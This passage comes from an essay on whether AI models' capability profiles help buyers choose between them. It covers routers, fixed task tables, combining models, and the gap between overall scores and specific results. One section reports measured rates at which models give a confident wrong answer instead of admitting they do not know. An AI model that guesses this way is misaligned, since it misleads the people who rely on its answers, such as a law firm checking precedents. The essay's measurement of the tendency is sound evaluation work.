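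In the terms used for human profiles, the routers relied on elevation and made little use of shape. A router also has less information than a psychologist, because it has to estimate a question's demands from its wording. Poor routing therefore doesn't prove that the models' profiles contain no useful information.

#### Choosing by type of task

Routers seem to get most of their benefit from matching models to broad types of task, which a buyer could do with a simple list. When Li and colleagues picked the best flagship model for each of their ten datasets, with hindsight, the average score was 69.2 per cent, compared with 68.6 for the best router and 66.0 for GPT-5. GPT-5 was the best model on seven of the ten, so the entire gain over GPT-5 came from the other three. More than half of that gain, and so most of the evidence here, came from one unusual dataset, SWE-Bench, a set of repairs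 to real software on which Claude Sonnet 4 scored 35 per cent and GPT-5 scored 17. On a set of self-contained programming problems, GPT-5 led Claude Sonnet 4 by 29 points. The two models may have different strengths in programming, or the way the researchers ran SWE-Bench may have suited one better than the other.

Lee got the largest gain of any real method with a fixed table that assigns one model to each combination of seven task types and three languages. The assigned models answered 262 of 294 questions correctly in each of two runs, compared with 245 for the best single model. But Lee built and tested the table on the same questions. Each of the 21 combinations has only 14 questions, and the gain averages less than one question per combination. Picking the best of 14 models on so few questions could easily produce a gain of that size by chance. The choice of best single model was also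 uncertain, because five models ranked first under different scoring rules and languages.

Results elsewhere depend on the available options. *VidRouteBench* (2026) reports predictable differences in which set-up generates the best video for a given request. When the researchers generated the videos again, 47 per cent of the perfect router's advantage reappeared. The same analysis of twelve commercial language models on RewardBench, which tests how well models judge answers, found almost no predictable specialisation. The researchers attribute the difference to the video pool's inclusion of cheap settings of the same generator, because a request's wording helps to show whether a cheap setting will be good enough.

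That explanation also applies to cost savings. The best router in the study by Li and colleagues matched GPT-5's accuracy at up to 31.7 per cent lower cost, and Lee's table cost $3.33 per run, compared with $7.69 for the best single model. Such savings need not depend on the shape of the models' profiles. If a cheap model can answer all the easy questions and an expensive one can also answer the hard ones, a router can save money just by recognising which questions are easy, even if the models differ only in overall ability.

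#### Combining models

A company can also combine several models' answers instead of choosing between them. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues, 2026) counted how many distinct, coherent ideas models could produce for 155 scientific questions, and found that groups of models outscored any single one. Models' scores correlated 0.76 with their scores on general questions, but their strengths varied by field. Gemini 2.5 Pro did well in condensed matter physics and less well in nanoscience, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet was strongest in neuroscience.

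The scores by field are not very reliable, since nine fields share 155 questions and each model's output varied greatly from one question to the next. The groups' success is also weaker evidence of specialisation than it seems. Models can come up with new ideas after seeing one another's, and some groups used more computing time. Five models with the same average strengths might still produce more ideas together than one.

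### Similar overall scores, different results

Profiles should be most useful for choosing between models with nearly equal overall scores, and the leading models of late 2026 are close. *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, compared with 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI reported in September that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year, so the five-point gap is about four months of progress.

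The two models score far apart on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for GPT-6 Astra.

A gap that wide could come from a small difference in general ability, even if the models' profiles have the same shape. Suppose a project has 15 steps and fails if any step goes wrong. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time will complete 21 per cent of projects, and one that gets each step right 94 per cent of the time will complete 40 per cent. Anthropic's table also gives about 21 per cent for its own Claude Opus 5.5, so the high score isn't a strength that all Claude models share.

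Guessing is a better example of a difference that an overall score can hide. Artificial Analysis takes the questions a model fails to answer correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, from October 2026, reported rates of 50 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon. In November, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* reported 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published by Epoch AI the same month, found that the two models roughly tied on Epoch AI's own index.

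Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, but one guesses at Astra's rate and the other at Carbon's. The first will give about 24 wrong answers and the second about 4. They would get the same score on a test that counts only correct answers, but a law firm checking precedents would much prefer the second, while someone collecting story ideas might not care. Guessing is also more a tendency than an ability, so a developer may be able to change it without adding to the model's knowledge. Prunty and colleagues expect such tendencies to matter more in choosing systems as abilities improve.

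A few contrasts like these do not establish that profiles usually help buyers. People notice them because they are large, but comparing models on many tests is likely to produce a large gap somewhere. If two equally able models differed only by chance on 30 independent benchmarks, at least one gap would exceed two standard deviations about three times in four. The tests of guessing also used maximum effort for Astra and Opus but high effort for Carbon. All these models come from three companies, any of which could reverse a contrast with its next release.

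Establishing a rule would take many pairs of models with matching overall scores. For each pair, researchers would use the two profiles to predict which model will do better on a new task, record the prediction, and then run both models on the task. Zhu's test with hidden economic benchmarks is the closest existing work.

A buyer with records of past work can avoid the problem by testing the candidate models on that work. If two models get different pass-or-fail results on a fifth of the tasks, and one model's overall success rate is ten percentage points higher, a trial of about 150 tasks has an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Having the same chance of detecting a five-point difference takes about 620 tasks. Published profiles can still help the buyer decide which models to include in the trial.
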